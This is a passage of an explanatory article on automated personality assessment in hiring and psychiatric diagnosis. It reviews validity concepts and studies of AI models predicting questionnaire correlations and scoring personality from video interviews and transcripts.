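# Automated personality assessment in hiring and clinical diagnosis: validity, accuracy and human review

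## Personality assessment and what experts contribute to it

Automated personality assessment uses software to score a person's personality from questionnaires, interviews, written text or games. Employers use the scores to choose among applicants, and clinicians use them, or consider using them, to diagnose patients and plan treatment. Before this software existed, psychologists, psychiatrists, recruiters and managers did this work themselves, and in most places they still do much of it.

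Suppose a woman applies to manage a shop. Under the older procedure, a recruiter gives her a questionnaire, a psychologist interprets the scores, and the area manager interviews her for forty minutes and decides. Under the newer one, she answers a few questions on her laptop's camera, and software uses the recording to score her traits and rank her. She may miss out on the job and its income, probably without learning why. The employer may hire someone who does badly, or turn away someone who would have done well, and will rarely find out about the second mistake.

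In a clinical case, a doctor might refer a man to a psychiatric clinic after years of broken relationships and several episodes of self-harm. A psychiatrist might see him twice, read his records, phone his sister and diagnose a personality disorder. Or he might fill in a questionnaire on a tablet and tell his life story to a chatbot, and the software would return a probable diagnosis. If the diagnosis is missed, he may go without treatment. Most people in England with traits of personality disorder receive no support, according to Mind, a British mental health charity. A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. The Mental Elf's *A global perspective on personality disorders* notes that some patients feel stigmatised by the label, and King, Bach and Kim (2026), in *Annual Report 2025 WPA Section of Personality Disorder*, count overprescribing among the field's pressing problems.

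Anyone who suggests that AI could reduce the need for experts in hiring and clinical diagnosis has to say which part of the experts' work it would take over. The experts' work depends on a few concepts from psychology.

### Traits and personality disorders

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way that people have to different degrees. The standard model of personality, the Big Five, describes people by five traits. Openness is curiosity and enjoyment of new ideas and experiences. Conscientiousness is orderliness, diligence and self-control. Extraversion is sociability and energy around other people. Agreeableness is warmth and willingness to cooperate, and neuroticism is a tendency towards worry, anger and low mood.

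An extreme score on one of these traits is not a disorder. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used data on some 1,400 people aged 55 to 64 in the St. Louis area who had completed a 240-item Big Five questionnaire. Each trait has 48 items scored from 0 to 4, so totals can range from 0 to 192. The average neuroticism score was 89, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 21. The highest score was 156, about three standard deviations above the average. That person presumably worries far more than most people, but someone can worry a great deal and still hold a job, keep friends and know what they want from life.

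To diagnose a personality disorder, a clinician has to establish that a person has a lasting pattern of personality and that it seriously impairs their life or relationships. In *What Is Disordered in a Personality Disorder?*, the psychiatrist Aftab (2026) argues that the disturbance lies in how people relate to themselves and others, not in their personality as a whole.

Clinicians diagnose personality disorders in two ways. The older way uses categories. The main section of DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, has ten: paranoid, schizoid, schizotypal, antisocial, borderline, histrionic, narcissistic, avoidant, dependent and obsessive–compulsive personality disorder. The clinician checks the patient against a list of criteria for each disorder. Borderline personality disorder requires at least five of nine criteria. 256 different combinations meet that requirement,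 and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one criterion. *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* lists this variety among the arguments for abandoning the categories. Another argument was that patients who qualify for one category often qualify for others too.

The newer method, used in ICD-11, grades severity. ICD-11 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which came into effect in 2022. The clinician judges how well the patient functions in aspects of the self (a stable identity, a fair view of their own worth, an ability to set and pursue goals) and in relationships (closeness, an understanding of how others see things, some capacity to handle conflict). The clinician then assigns one of five levels, which are no impairment, personality difficulty, and mild, moderate or severe personality disorder. *Practical implications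 of ICD-11 personality disorder classifications* explains that only the last three are disorders. For a disorder to be diagnosed, the problems must also have lasted a long time, typically two years or more, and appear across a range of situations.

After determining severity, the clinician may add trait descriptors: negative affectivity, detachment, dissociality, disinhibition and anankastia (rigid perfectionism and overcontrol). These traits partly match the Big Five, though King and colleagues treat the two sets as practically the same. Negative affectivity is close to high neuroticism and detachment to low extraversion, but openness has no obvious counterpart.

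DSM-5 also contains a graded model, in a back section for emerging methods. Clark (2025), in *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, finds it much like ICD-11's, except that the DSM version requires at least one pathological trait as well as impaired functioning, while in ICD-11 the traits are optional. This difference matters for anyone designing a test. In 2024 a workgroup recommended replacing the existing diagnoses in the manual's main section with a single diagnosis of "personality disorder", according to *DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders* (Psychiatric News, 2024). Oldham (2025), a member of that workgroup, reported in *Personality Disorders Update* that the manual's steering committee had approved a draft, but that the association had yet to give final approval.

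Countries are adopting ICD-11 at different speeds. In April 2026, King and colleagues reported that Scotland was already using it, Finland and Sweden were preparing for it by 2027, and Denmark, Norway and Germany were somewhat further behind. For some years, the same person could therefore be diagnosed with "borderline personality disorder" at one clinic and "moderate personality disorder" at another, so developers of diagnostic software have to decide which diagnosis it should aim for.

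### Ways of gathering the material

Self-report questionnaires are the cheapest source of information about personality. People rate statements about themselves, and a scoring key adds up the answers. One example is the Personality Disorder Severity scale for ICD-11, which has been translated into 32 languages. On most questionnaires a higher answer means more of what the item measures, but on many of this scale's items the healthy answer is in the middle. The item on self-control, as Clark describes it, runs from acting so rashly that it causes serious problems to being so overcontrolled that one gets little out of life. The weakness of all such questionnaires is that they depend on people knowing themselves and answering honestly. The applicant for the shop job can easily guess which answers make her look conscientious.

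Informants are people who know the person being assessed, such as a sister, colleague or former boss. They notice things that the person does not, though they see only part of the person's life. Clark reports that self-ratings and informants' ratings agree moderately, depending on how visible the trait is and how the two people are related. Researchers seldom collect both. Clark cites a review of studies on the graded DSM model in which only 5.9% of the studies used more than one method.

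In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions and rates the answers by set rules. A semi-structured interview also has a script, but the interviewer can add follow-up questions or drop some of the scripted ones. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* describes the interview for the graded DSM model, which is semi-structured and has separate modules for functioning, traits and specific disorders. ICD-11 had no equivalent interview for several years; King and colleagues announced one for release in 2026. Employers also use structured interviews, in which a panel scores each candidate's answers on a scale.

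The ordinary clinical interview has no script. The clinician follows up whatever the patient brings up, which can reveal something that no prepared list contains. However, *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* (Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as finding unstructured interviews less reliable and less valid than structured ones. The area manager's forty-minute chat is also an unstructured interview.

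Software can draw on any of this material. It can also hold the conversation itself, or work from text that people wrote for another purpose. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the approaches it distinguishes.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

Psychologists mostly use correlations to judge these methods. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Suppose five patients fill in a questionnaire about their difficulties, and a clinician rates the same patients without seeing their answers. Higher numbers mean worse problems.

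| Patient | Questionnaire | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Both columns average 3. Subtracting 3 from every score, multiplying each patient's two results and adding the products gives 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 6. Dividing this by 10, the largest total possible given the spread of the scores, gives a correlation of 0.6.

Psychologists regard 0.6 as a fairly strong correlation, yet patient A reports the fewest problems of the five and is in the middle of the clinician's ratings. Correlation is also unaffected by the general level of the scores. If the clinician had rated everybody two points higher, the correlation would still be 0.6, but more of the five might have received a diagnosis.

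Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers may estimate it by testing the same people twice some weeks apart, having two interviewers rate the same patient, or checking whether the items of a questionnaire agree with each other. Low reliability limits how closely a score can track anything else, because part of the score varies at random. The amount of error in one person's score has to be calculated separately. High reliability alone doesn't show that a measure is valid, since shoe size comes out nearly the same every time but doesn't measure conscientiousness.

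Convergent validity is how strongly a score correlates with other accepted measures of the same trait. For example, Clark reports that the developers of the ICD-11 severity scale for personality disorder found a correlation of 0.60 between its scores and clinicians' ratings of the disorder. Clark also reports that a second team found correlations of 0.61 with clinicians' ratings and 0.63 with a structured interview. The table uses invented patients to show roughly how much disagreement remains at correlations of this size.

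Criterion validity is how strongly a score correlates with the outcome it is meant to predict. For the shop job, that outcome might be a supervisor's rating a year later. A video-interview score could agree well with a personality questionnaire and still not predict who runs a shop well. It could also predict supervisors' ratings for the wrong reason, for instance because both the software and supervisors rate fluent speakers more highly. Criterion validity is harder to establish in psychiatry because no blood test can show whether the man in the clinic has a personality disorder. A score is usually checked against another assessment, at best a careful structured interview.

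Hunsley and Mash (2020) point out in *The Role of Assessment in Evidence‑Based Practice* that the evidence for a measure, including figures like these, always depends on the people in the sample and the purpose of the assessment. They therefore think it could be misleading to ask which tool for a condition has the best support without saying whether the aim is to screen, diagnose or monitor treatment.

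### The six tasks of expert input

Expert input is the work a trained person does in an assessment. It consists of six tasks.

1. Choosing what to measure. For the applicant, this means working out which traits the job calls for; for the patient, which conditions could explain his difficulties.
2. Choosing or building the instrument: finding a questionnaire or interview with evidence for this purpose and this kind of person, or writing a new one.
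3. Gathering the material. Someone has to put the questions, notice evasions, and get hold of records or relatives.
4. Scoring it, which may mean adding up ticks or may mean judging how disturbed an answer is.
5. Combining the scores and everything else into a decision: hire or reject, diagnose or not, and at what severity.
6. Explaining that decision to the person it affects, and answering for it if it turns out to be wrong.

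The list is close to what the profession expects of its members. *A Review of Psychological Assessment Practice in the Philippines*, by Tarroja, Alcala and colleagues, cites a definition of proficiency that includes judging whether tools are valid, assembling a set of them, administering, scoring and interpreting them, and integrating the results. Hunsley and Mash emphasize the fifth task. They see assessment as fundamentally decision-making, in which the psychologist forms hypotheses and tests them against data that may be incomplete or contradictory.

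Software may take over one task and leave the others to people. The system that Hussain and colleagues built performs the fourth task, estimating Big Five scores from transcripts of life-story interviews. People had already chosen to measure the Big Five, picked the questionnaire used to check the system's estimates, and interviewed the participants. Nobody had to make or defend a decision about any participant.

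### Who the expert is, and how often experts use standardized methods

The expert in a personality assessment may be a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a recruiter or a line manager. A psychologist has usually studied test theory at university. A psychiatrist is a physician with years of specialist training in mental illness, though often much less in measurement. Recruiters may hold a certificate for one particular questionnaire, and many line managers have no training in interviewing. Even within health care, training varies widely. ICD-11 has to be usable in countries where, as Clark notes, community health workers and traditional healers often provide the only care available. A tool that adds nothing to a good psychologist's assessment might still improve on a hurried manager's, so the result of any comparison between software and experts depends on which experts the researchers recruited.

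Trained professionals do not always use the methods that their field's research favours. Navandi and colleagues surveyed 585 clinicians, mostly in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, about how they assess depression. A third were psychologists, 29% were nurses and only 4% were psychiatrists. With at least some patients, 83% used unstructured interviews, 83% used rating scales, 65% used semi-structured interviews and 40% used structured ones. On average, the clinicians gave rating scales to about half of their patients. They needed a median of one hour to identify depression in a typical patient, with answers ranging from three minutes to fifteen hours.

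For the fifth task, 80% said they used their own clinical judgement to combine the findings. Only 11% used a statistical method, also called mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule merges the scores into a decision. The respondents were self-selected and the survey was about depression, so the percentages are only a rough guide to practice with personality disorders. The researchers suspect that clinicians overstated their use of standardized methods, since people tend to report what they consider good practice.

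Other surveys also find partial use of standardized measures. Hunsley and Mash cite a survey of American psychologists in which 39% often used measures to follow a patient's progress in treatment. In *Experience with standardized assessments in child and adolescent psychiatry*, Swiss trainees rated their own use at about 55 to 61 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and those trained in cognitive behavioural therapy gave higher ratings. Hussain and colleagues write that only about half of psychologists routinely use standardized assessments, but the works they cite for this are up to 27 years old, and one is about a different subject. None of these surveys covered recruiters or line managers.

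Three quarters of the clinicians whom Navandi and colleagues surveyed agreed that standardized methods of proven quality are important, and 17% disagreed. Those who relied on their own judgement to combine the findings believed themselves more accurate than an assessment by AI alone, but the survey did not test this.

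## Predicting correlations between questionnaire items is not assessing a person

In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked AI models and psychologists to predict how strongly the answers to two questionnaire statements correlate across a large group of people, and most of the psychologists did worse. The researchers suggest that AI might help to automate such work, "reducing the need for expert input" in fields like hiring and diagnosis. But nobody in the study assessed a person, and recruiters and clinicians don't normally have to predict such correlations.

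### The comparison with academics

One pair of statements in the test was "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". People who agree with one probably tend to disagree with the other, so a negative correlation is a fair guess, but it could be −0.1 or −0.5. Schoenegger and colleagues used 249 such pairs, made from 103 statements in the SAPA Personality Inventory. About 125,000 people had already answered that inventory, so the researchers knew the true correlations. They chose the pairs so that a third had correlations below −0.2, a third above 0.2, and the rest in between.

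They recruited 254 laypeople online, and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science through mailing lists and social media. Of the academics, 36% were professors and 44% were graduate students. Each participant saw 30 random pairs and estimated each pair's correlation on a slider from −1 to 1. The laypeople first had to pass a short lesson on correlation, which the academics could skip.

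GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two leading general language models of 2024, estimated the correlations for all 249 pairs three times. Their long prompt included instructions to act as an expert, reason step by step, look for reasons against their own estimate and take a deep breath. The fifth competitor was PersonalityMap, a neural network that only predicts the correlation between two statements. The company Spark Wave trained it on 992,003 pairs of items with known correlations, leaving out all the statements in the test.

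| | Mean error | Experts beaten | Correlation of pooled predictions with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | – | 0.88 |
| Experts | 0.20 | – | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 70% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 86% | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 99% | 0.91 |

The mean error is the average distance between a prediction and the true correlation. A model beat an expert if its prediction was closer to the true correlation on more than half of the pairs the expert had answered. The academics' mean errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.86.

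The order is different in the last column, where the researchers used the median of all the experts' predictions for each pair (at least 18) and did the same for the laypeople. Pooling cancels much of the error, because one person guesses too high where another guesses too low. The pooled experts' mean error was significantly lower than GPT-4o's and not significantly different from that of Claude 3 Opus or PersonalityMap. Their predictions also followed the pattern of the true correlations more closely than either language model's did. Even the pooled laypeople did better than the language models on that measure, though the difference was only just outside the margin of error, if at all.

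This reversal arose partly because the researchers pooled only three nearly identical runs of each language model. When they later ran GPT-4o 30 times, at a setting that makes its output more varied, its median prediction no longer differed significantly from PersonalityMap's on the measure in the last column. They also found no significant difference between any of the five when they checked only whether predictions correctly identified correlations as negative, near zero or positive. The models thus seem to outperform individual people mostly in estimating the size of correlations. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that language models are good at estimating how large such correlations usually are, while people's pooled predictions are better at identifying which pairs correlate most strongly.

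Two of the researchers had a possible conflict of interest. In an earlier version of the paper, *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024), the team declared that Greenberg and Grishin had created PersonalityMap. Greenberg had also founded Positly, which the team used to recruit the laypeople, and GuidedTrack, the software it used to run the survey. However, the team registered its main analyses in advance and published its data, which leaves less room for choosing a flattering result.

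The researchers list several limitations. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus may have been trained on the SAPA data, although the team could not find these particular correlations publicly available. All the items were self-descriptions from one inventory. The human participants were not paid extra for accuracy, so some may not have tried very hard. The researchers also expect a specialised model to do much worse on statements unlike those in its training data.

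In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the first version "anecdotal evidence, or perhaps proof of concept", but was satisfied after the revision. Another still did not see how predictions about items would lead to uses in hiring and healthcare, and asked the team either to scale back its claims or to "explain exactly how predicted item correlations would be used in practice". The published paper keeps the claims. It gives reasons why researchers who build questionnaires would want such predictions, but does not describe how to use them to assess an applicant or a patient.

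### From item correlations to one person

Predicting how items correlate across a population is a different task from estimating one person's trait, and both differ from predicting that person's job performance or diagnosis. Schoenegger and colleagues tested the models only on predicting item correlations.

Success at predicting correlations between items doesn't carry over to assessing a person, as the following example shows. Suppose five people apply to manage the shop. They rate two statements from 1 to 5, "I finish what I start" and "I keep my things tidy", and the employer adds the two ratings to get a rough score for conscientiousness. The last two columns show the ratings a supervisor would give them after a year, in two different shops.

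| Applicant | Finishes | Tidy | Total | Rating in shop X | Rating in shop Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Both items average 3, and the correlation between them, calculated as for the five patients earlier, is 0.8.

A program that predicted exactly 0.8 from the wording of the two statements would be as accurate as possible, but its prediction would contain no information about how conscientious applicant E is. If A and E had handed in each other's answers, the correlation would still be 0.8, even though the highest scorer would now be the lowest.

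The correlation becomes useful once E has answered one of the items. Because the two columns have the same average and spread, the best straight-line guess for her second answer is 3 plus 0.8 times the distance of her first answer from 3. Her first answer was 5, so the guess is 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, close to her actual second answer of 5. Good predictions of item correlations could therefore help to shorten a questionnaire, which is probably the best case for the suggestion that AI could reduce the need for long questionnaires and expert input. But 0.8 is very high for two single items. At a correlation of 0.3 the guess would be 3.6, little better than assuming that E is average. Even with a high correlation, the information that separates E from A comes from E's own answer. The employer also wouldn't need predicted correlations for an established questionnaire because, as one of the reviewers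 pointed out, real ones are easy to obtain.

Predicting a correlation correctly also doesn't show that the answers are true. If some applicants exaggerate their virtues more than others, they will rate themselves too high on both statements, which tends to raise the correlation. A program can predict this inflated correlation accurately even though the exaggerators' trait scores are wrong. Another reviewer raised a version of this problem, and Schoenegger and colleagues accept that AI models may reproduce the biases of self-report along with real connections between traits.

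Predicting job performance requires yet another kind of evidence. As an extreme, invented example, suppose the two items correlate at 0.8 in both shop X and shop Y. In shop X, where the work may be mainly stock and accounts, the total score correlates with the supervisor's ratings at 0.95. In shop Y, where trade may depend more on charm, that correlation is 0. The employer can't tell from the correlation between the items which kind of shop she runs. To find out, she has to compare scores with the later performance of people who did the job.

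Statements about distrust and fear of abandonment may correlate in the general population, and a program may predict how strongly. But to diagnose a personality disorder, a clinician has to find out whether a particular patient's problems have lasted for years and how badly they impair the patient's life.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are old models, and newer ones may well predict item correlations more accurately. That wouldn't affect the argument, because the example already assumes perfect prediction. Zhang and Ma (2026) also found some direct evidence of a gap between the levels. Language models acting as "digital twins" of human respondents showed high accuracy in the aggregate but weaker correlations at the level of single items. Researchers can test language models on individuals, as Wright, Ringwald and colleagues did in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of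 brief open-ended text*, but then the model needs something that the individual has written or said.

### SurveyBot3000

SurveyBot3000, which Hommel and Arslan describe in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, is closely related to PersonalityMap. It converts each statement into 768 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point, and sentences with similar meanings have points close together. It then uses the similarity of two points as the predicted correlation.

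Off-the-shelf models of this type are poor at distinguishing opposites. The one Hommel and Arslan started from scored "I am the life of the party" as about equally similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) and "I make friends easily" (0.32). They therefore retrained it, first on pairs of sentences that contradict or support each other, so that contradictions would get negative values, and then on about 74,000 pairs of survey items with known correlations.

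In a pilot test on 87,153 item pairs not seen in training, the model's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.71. Hommel and Arslan then assembled 246 items from a wider range of fields and registered the model's predictions before collecting answers, 387 people's worth of which they kept in the analysis. The correlation fell to 0.59. Accuracy was lowest for items about attitudes, at 0.34, and highest for items from occupational psychology, at 0.75. An employer could easily misread that last figure, which describes how well the model predicts correlations between people's answers about their work. The study did not measure job performance.

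The 0.59 and PersonalityMap's 0.91 are not comparable, because Schoenegger and colleagues deliberately included many pairs with sizeable correlations, and a high figure is easier to reach when the true values vary widely. When they ran SurveyBot3000 on the same pairs, it did about as well as PersonalityMap, but its training data had included the SAPA items. Still, the drop from the pilot to the second test suggests caution about any program tested on only one inventory.

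### Questionnaires from astrology and an oven manual

In August 2026, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published a study in *iScience* in which GPT-4 wrote two questionnaires, one from DSM-5 passages on personality disorders and the other from an astrology textbook. Before anyone had filled them in, GPT-4 predicted the average answer to each item and the correlations between items. Then 600 people completed both questionnaires and a standard Big Five questionnaire.

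TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4's estimated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.71 for the DSM-5 items and 0.85 for the astrology items. For the relations between items, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.69. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the questionnaires had not existed on the internet, so GPT-4 can't have learned the results in training.

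GPT-4 was thus better at predicting average answers for the worse of the two questionnaires, the astrology one. Its items did not correlate with each other as the textbook said they should. TherapyToronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses* quotes Monsa as saying that the traits astrologers ascribe to the fire signs, for example, "don't actually go together in real population". A model can evidently predict people's average answers to a questionnaire even when its items don't form a sound measure of anything.

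The astrology items did have some predictive value, but reports differ on how much. TherapyToronto, which carries the publisher's announcement, reports that answers to both questionnaires predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five questionnaire did, while TechRadar reports that the astrology items did worse on mental health. Either way, the predictions about individuals came from the 600 participants' answers, since GPT-4's own estimates, made in advance, were the same for every participant.

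The researchers also gave GPT-4 a Bosch oven manual and a description of a landscape from *The Lord of the Rings*. It produced items from these that looked like personality questions, though some were weak in meaning, narrow or poorly connected. An item can therefore sound like psychology without having any basis in it, so someone has to check. The researchers warn that predicting average answers doesn't establish that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals. Monsa expects clinicians to use such questionnaires for diagnosis eventually, but only after psychologists have validated them. Monsa also sees a risk of culturally biased or stigmatising items, because the models learned mostly from Western texts in English.

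### What these tools can speed up

Such tools help with only one of the six tasks of expert input, choosing or building the instrument. Suppose a psychologist wants a short scale of conscientiousness for shop managers. A language model can draft 50 statements in a minute or so. A program like SurveyBot3000 can predict the correlations for all 1,225 pairs, and she can use these predictions to drop statements that duplicate others or don't fit.

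She can also estimate the scale's reliability, here meaning how far its items agree with each other. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If she keeps six items and the program predicts an average correlation of 0.3, the estimated reliability is 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72, which many psychologists would accept for a short scale. But if the true average is 0.2, the reliability is only 1.2 / 2 = 0.60. An error of that size is quite possible. Hommel and Arslan found that predicted and actual reliabilities correlated at 0.84 across a mixture of real and randomly assembled scales, but at 0.64 among the 57 real ones, which resemble each other more.

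The program does better at predicting how whole scales correlate with each other (0.84), because errors on single items partly cancel out. It can therefore help check whether a new scale measures an old trait under a new name, as critics have said of "grit" and conscientiousness. Reviewers could also use it to spot reliabilities that look too good. Hommel and Arslan write that the predictions "will always require careful follow-up with empirical data".

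The evidence on using AI to draft questionnaires is fairly encouraging. Pangea Lab's *“Hot Paper” Spotlight* describes a study in which Big Five scales written entirely by AI performed as well as or better than the usual ones. In *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories* (2025), 682 people completed a human-written questionnaire and one of three versions written by ChatGPT, and the versions were generally comparable in quality. However, ChatGPT failed to improve particular properties of its own questionnaire.

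AI can also help plan the checks on a new scale. Before collecting data, psychologists usually write down which other measures the scale should correlate with, and how strongly. Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini do this for nine scales and subscales that experts had already made predictions about. The models' predictions agreed strongly with the experts' and were roughly as accurate.

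Some researchers also hope to test draft questionnaires on simulated people. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated answers with those of 111 Italian students. Their subtitle answers the question with "Maybe not yet." They point out that simulated answers must not only produce plausible scores but also vary as much as real people's answers and show the same relations between traits.

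## How tools score personality from speech, text and games

Software that scores individuals works from what they have said, written or done, unlike PersonalityMap and SurveyBot3000. Developers build it in three main ways: they train a statistical model on recorded interviews with people whose trait scores they already have, prompt a general language model to rate a transcript, or compare how applicants and current employees play computer games.

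### Training a model on video interviews

The laptop interview for the shop job is an automated video interview. Vendors have published little evidence on how well such interviews measure personality, so Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built their own models for *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021). They used 1,073 mock interviews, 324 with online workers and 749 with students. Their models are simpler than today's language models, but the article documents every step.

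Software first converts the recorded interview into numbers. One program transcribes the answers. Others count the total words, the words in about 70 categories such as anxiety or assent, and each word or two-word phrase that at least 2% of interviewees used. They also calculate the share of words longer than six letters. Audio software measures pitch, loudness, speech rate and voice quality. Video software tracks head position and 19 facial movements. It also measures how often two movements occur together, because in a genuine smile the muscles around the eyes move along with the mouth.

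Each interviewee in the training data also needs a label, the trait score that the model should reproduce. Hickman and colleagues tried two kinds. One was the interviewee's own score on a Big Five questionnaire of 50 or 60 items. The other was the average rating from at least three psychology students or research assistants, whom the researchers call interviewers although they only watched the recording. These raters had an hour or two of training beforehand.

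The model itself is a weighted sum. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the features of a recording, the predicted trait score is *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, and fitting the model means finding the weights *b*. With so many features and only a few hundred interviewees, ordinary fitting would produce weights that suit the training interviews almost perfectly and fail on new ones. Hickman and colleagues therefore used elastic net regression, which looks for the weights that minimise

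sum of squared prediction errors + λ[α Σ|*b*| + (1 − α) Σ*b*²/2].

λ determines how strongly the method penalises large weights, and α determines the mix of the two penalties. The Σ|*b*| penalty can reduce a weight to exactly zero, which drops the feature from the model, while the Σ*b*² penalty only shrinks weights. The researchers held back a tenth of the interviews, used the rest to choose λ and α and fit the weights, and tested the result on the held-back tenth. They repeated this until they had tested on every interview once.

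To score a new applicant, the software calculates her features, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. All three extraversion models trained on interviewers' ratings gave higher scores to applicants who said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied more in how much they smiled. More words and longer words raised the conscientiousness score, and words of assent such as "OK" and "yes" lowered it. Phrases containing "help" raised agreeableness. Words carried more than 80% of the total weight for agreeableness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and openness, but about a third for extraversion.

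Hickman and colleagues tested models on samples of people who had answered different questions, and found that the models predicted interviewers' ratings of personality much better than self-reports. Predictions from models trained on interviewers' ratings correlated with such ratings at 0.37 on average, and at 0.64 for extraversion. For models trained on self-reports, the correlation with self-reports was 0.07.

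One reason is that the interviewers based their ratings on the same few minutes of behaviour that the software analysed. When people fill in a questionnaire, they draw on years of thoughts and habits, most of which don't show in a short recording. Interviewers' ratings also correlated only weakly with self-reports, at 0.33 for extraversion, 0.30 for agreeableness, 0.20 for emotional stability, 0.15 for openness and 0.09 for conscientiousness. If a program reproduced the interviewers' conscientiousness ratings perfectly, its scores would therefore correlate with self-reports at only 0.09.

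One product's "conscientiousness" score could measure how conscientious an applicant seems in an interview, while another's measures how conscientious she considers herself. An interview impression may be useful to an employer, but it can include prejudice. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on interviewers' ratings may generalize to new samples partly because raters share stereotypes about appearance.

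According to a summary by SIOP, the American professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, the study recommends training models on interviewers' ratings and choosing to assess visible traits "such as agreeableness and extraversion". Extraversion fits the evidence, but agreeableness is a doubtful example. When the researchers applied two of their three agreeableness models to new samples, agreement with interviewers dropped from above 0.40 to 0.28.

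A much simpler program can come fairly close to the average result. In *Examining personality assessment in asynchronous video interviews (AVI)*, Cronje (2025) wrote one that only counts keywords in the transcript. Its scores for 161 mock candidates correlated with trained raters' scores at 0.29 overall, though agreement varied considerably between traits.

### Asking a language model for a score

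Zero-shot scoring means asking a general language model for a score without training it on scored examples, so anyone with a transcript can do it. Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, tested it on 685 people who recorded mock applications for a management traineeship. They answered eight questions, four about extraversion and four about conscientiousness. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the transcript and a prompt that told the model to act as a psychologist. It stated which trait each question was about and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on both traits, with reasons. Four trained observers also rated the recordings, and the applicants filled in a questionnaire.

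Zhang and colleagues report agreement as *R*², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances from the average. A perfect tool gets 1, a tool that gives everybody the average score gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same interviews.

| *R*² | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
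| Extraversion, observers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness, observers | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion, self-report | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Conscientiousness, self-report | below 0 | below 0 | 0.03 |

GPT-4, with no training on such interviews, matched observers' ratings more closely than the trained network did on extraversion, but less closely on conscientiousness. Like the scores from Hickman and colleagues' models, its scores agreed much more with observers' ratings than with self-reports, even though it had not been trained on either.

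The prompt strongly affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 what each question was meant to measure, its *R*² with observers' conscientiousness ratings was about zero. *R*² rose to 0.41 when they named the narrower aspect of conscientiousness behind each question, such as diligence or organization, and averaged GPT-4's ratings of these aspects. For extraversion, however, *R*² was highest (0.63) when the prompt gave no such information. A developer who adjusts the prompt to improve the scoring of one trait may therefore make the scoring of another worse.

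Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same transcript can get different scores. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4 twice on identical text, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.79 for extraversion and 0.61 for conscientiousness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At higher temperatures, GPT-4's extraversion scores generally agreed better with the observers, but the scores of people who took the interview twice became less consistent.

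In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) got steadier output with a low temperature setting. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 50 transcripts three times, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 1.00 for the five traits. These figures describe the average of the three runs, according to an earlier version of the study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025). By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.81 for an average of three runs corresponds to about 0.59 for a single run, so a user who runs the prompt once would get less consistent scores than the published figures suggest.

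Zhu and colleagues also compared a plain request for scores with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and found little benefit from the reasoning. That comparison is hard to interpret because both prompts, as printed in the earlier version of the paper, ask for the same three steps of reasoning.

Running one model several times and averaging removes random variation but leaves any error that the model makes every time. Averaging across different models can remove some of that as well. If each of *k* models correlates with self-reports at *r*, and the models correlate with each other at *c*, their average correlates with self-reports at

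*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

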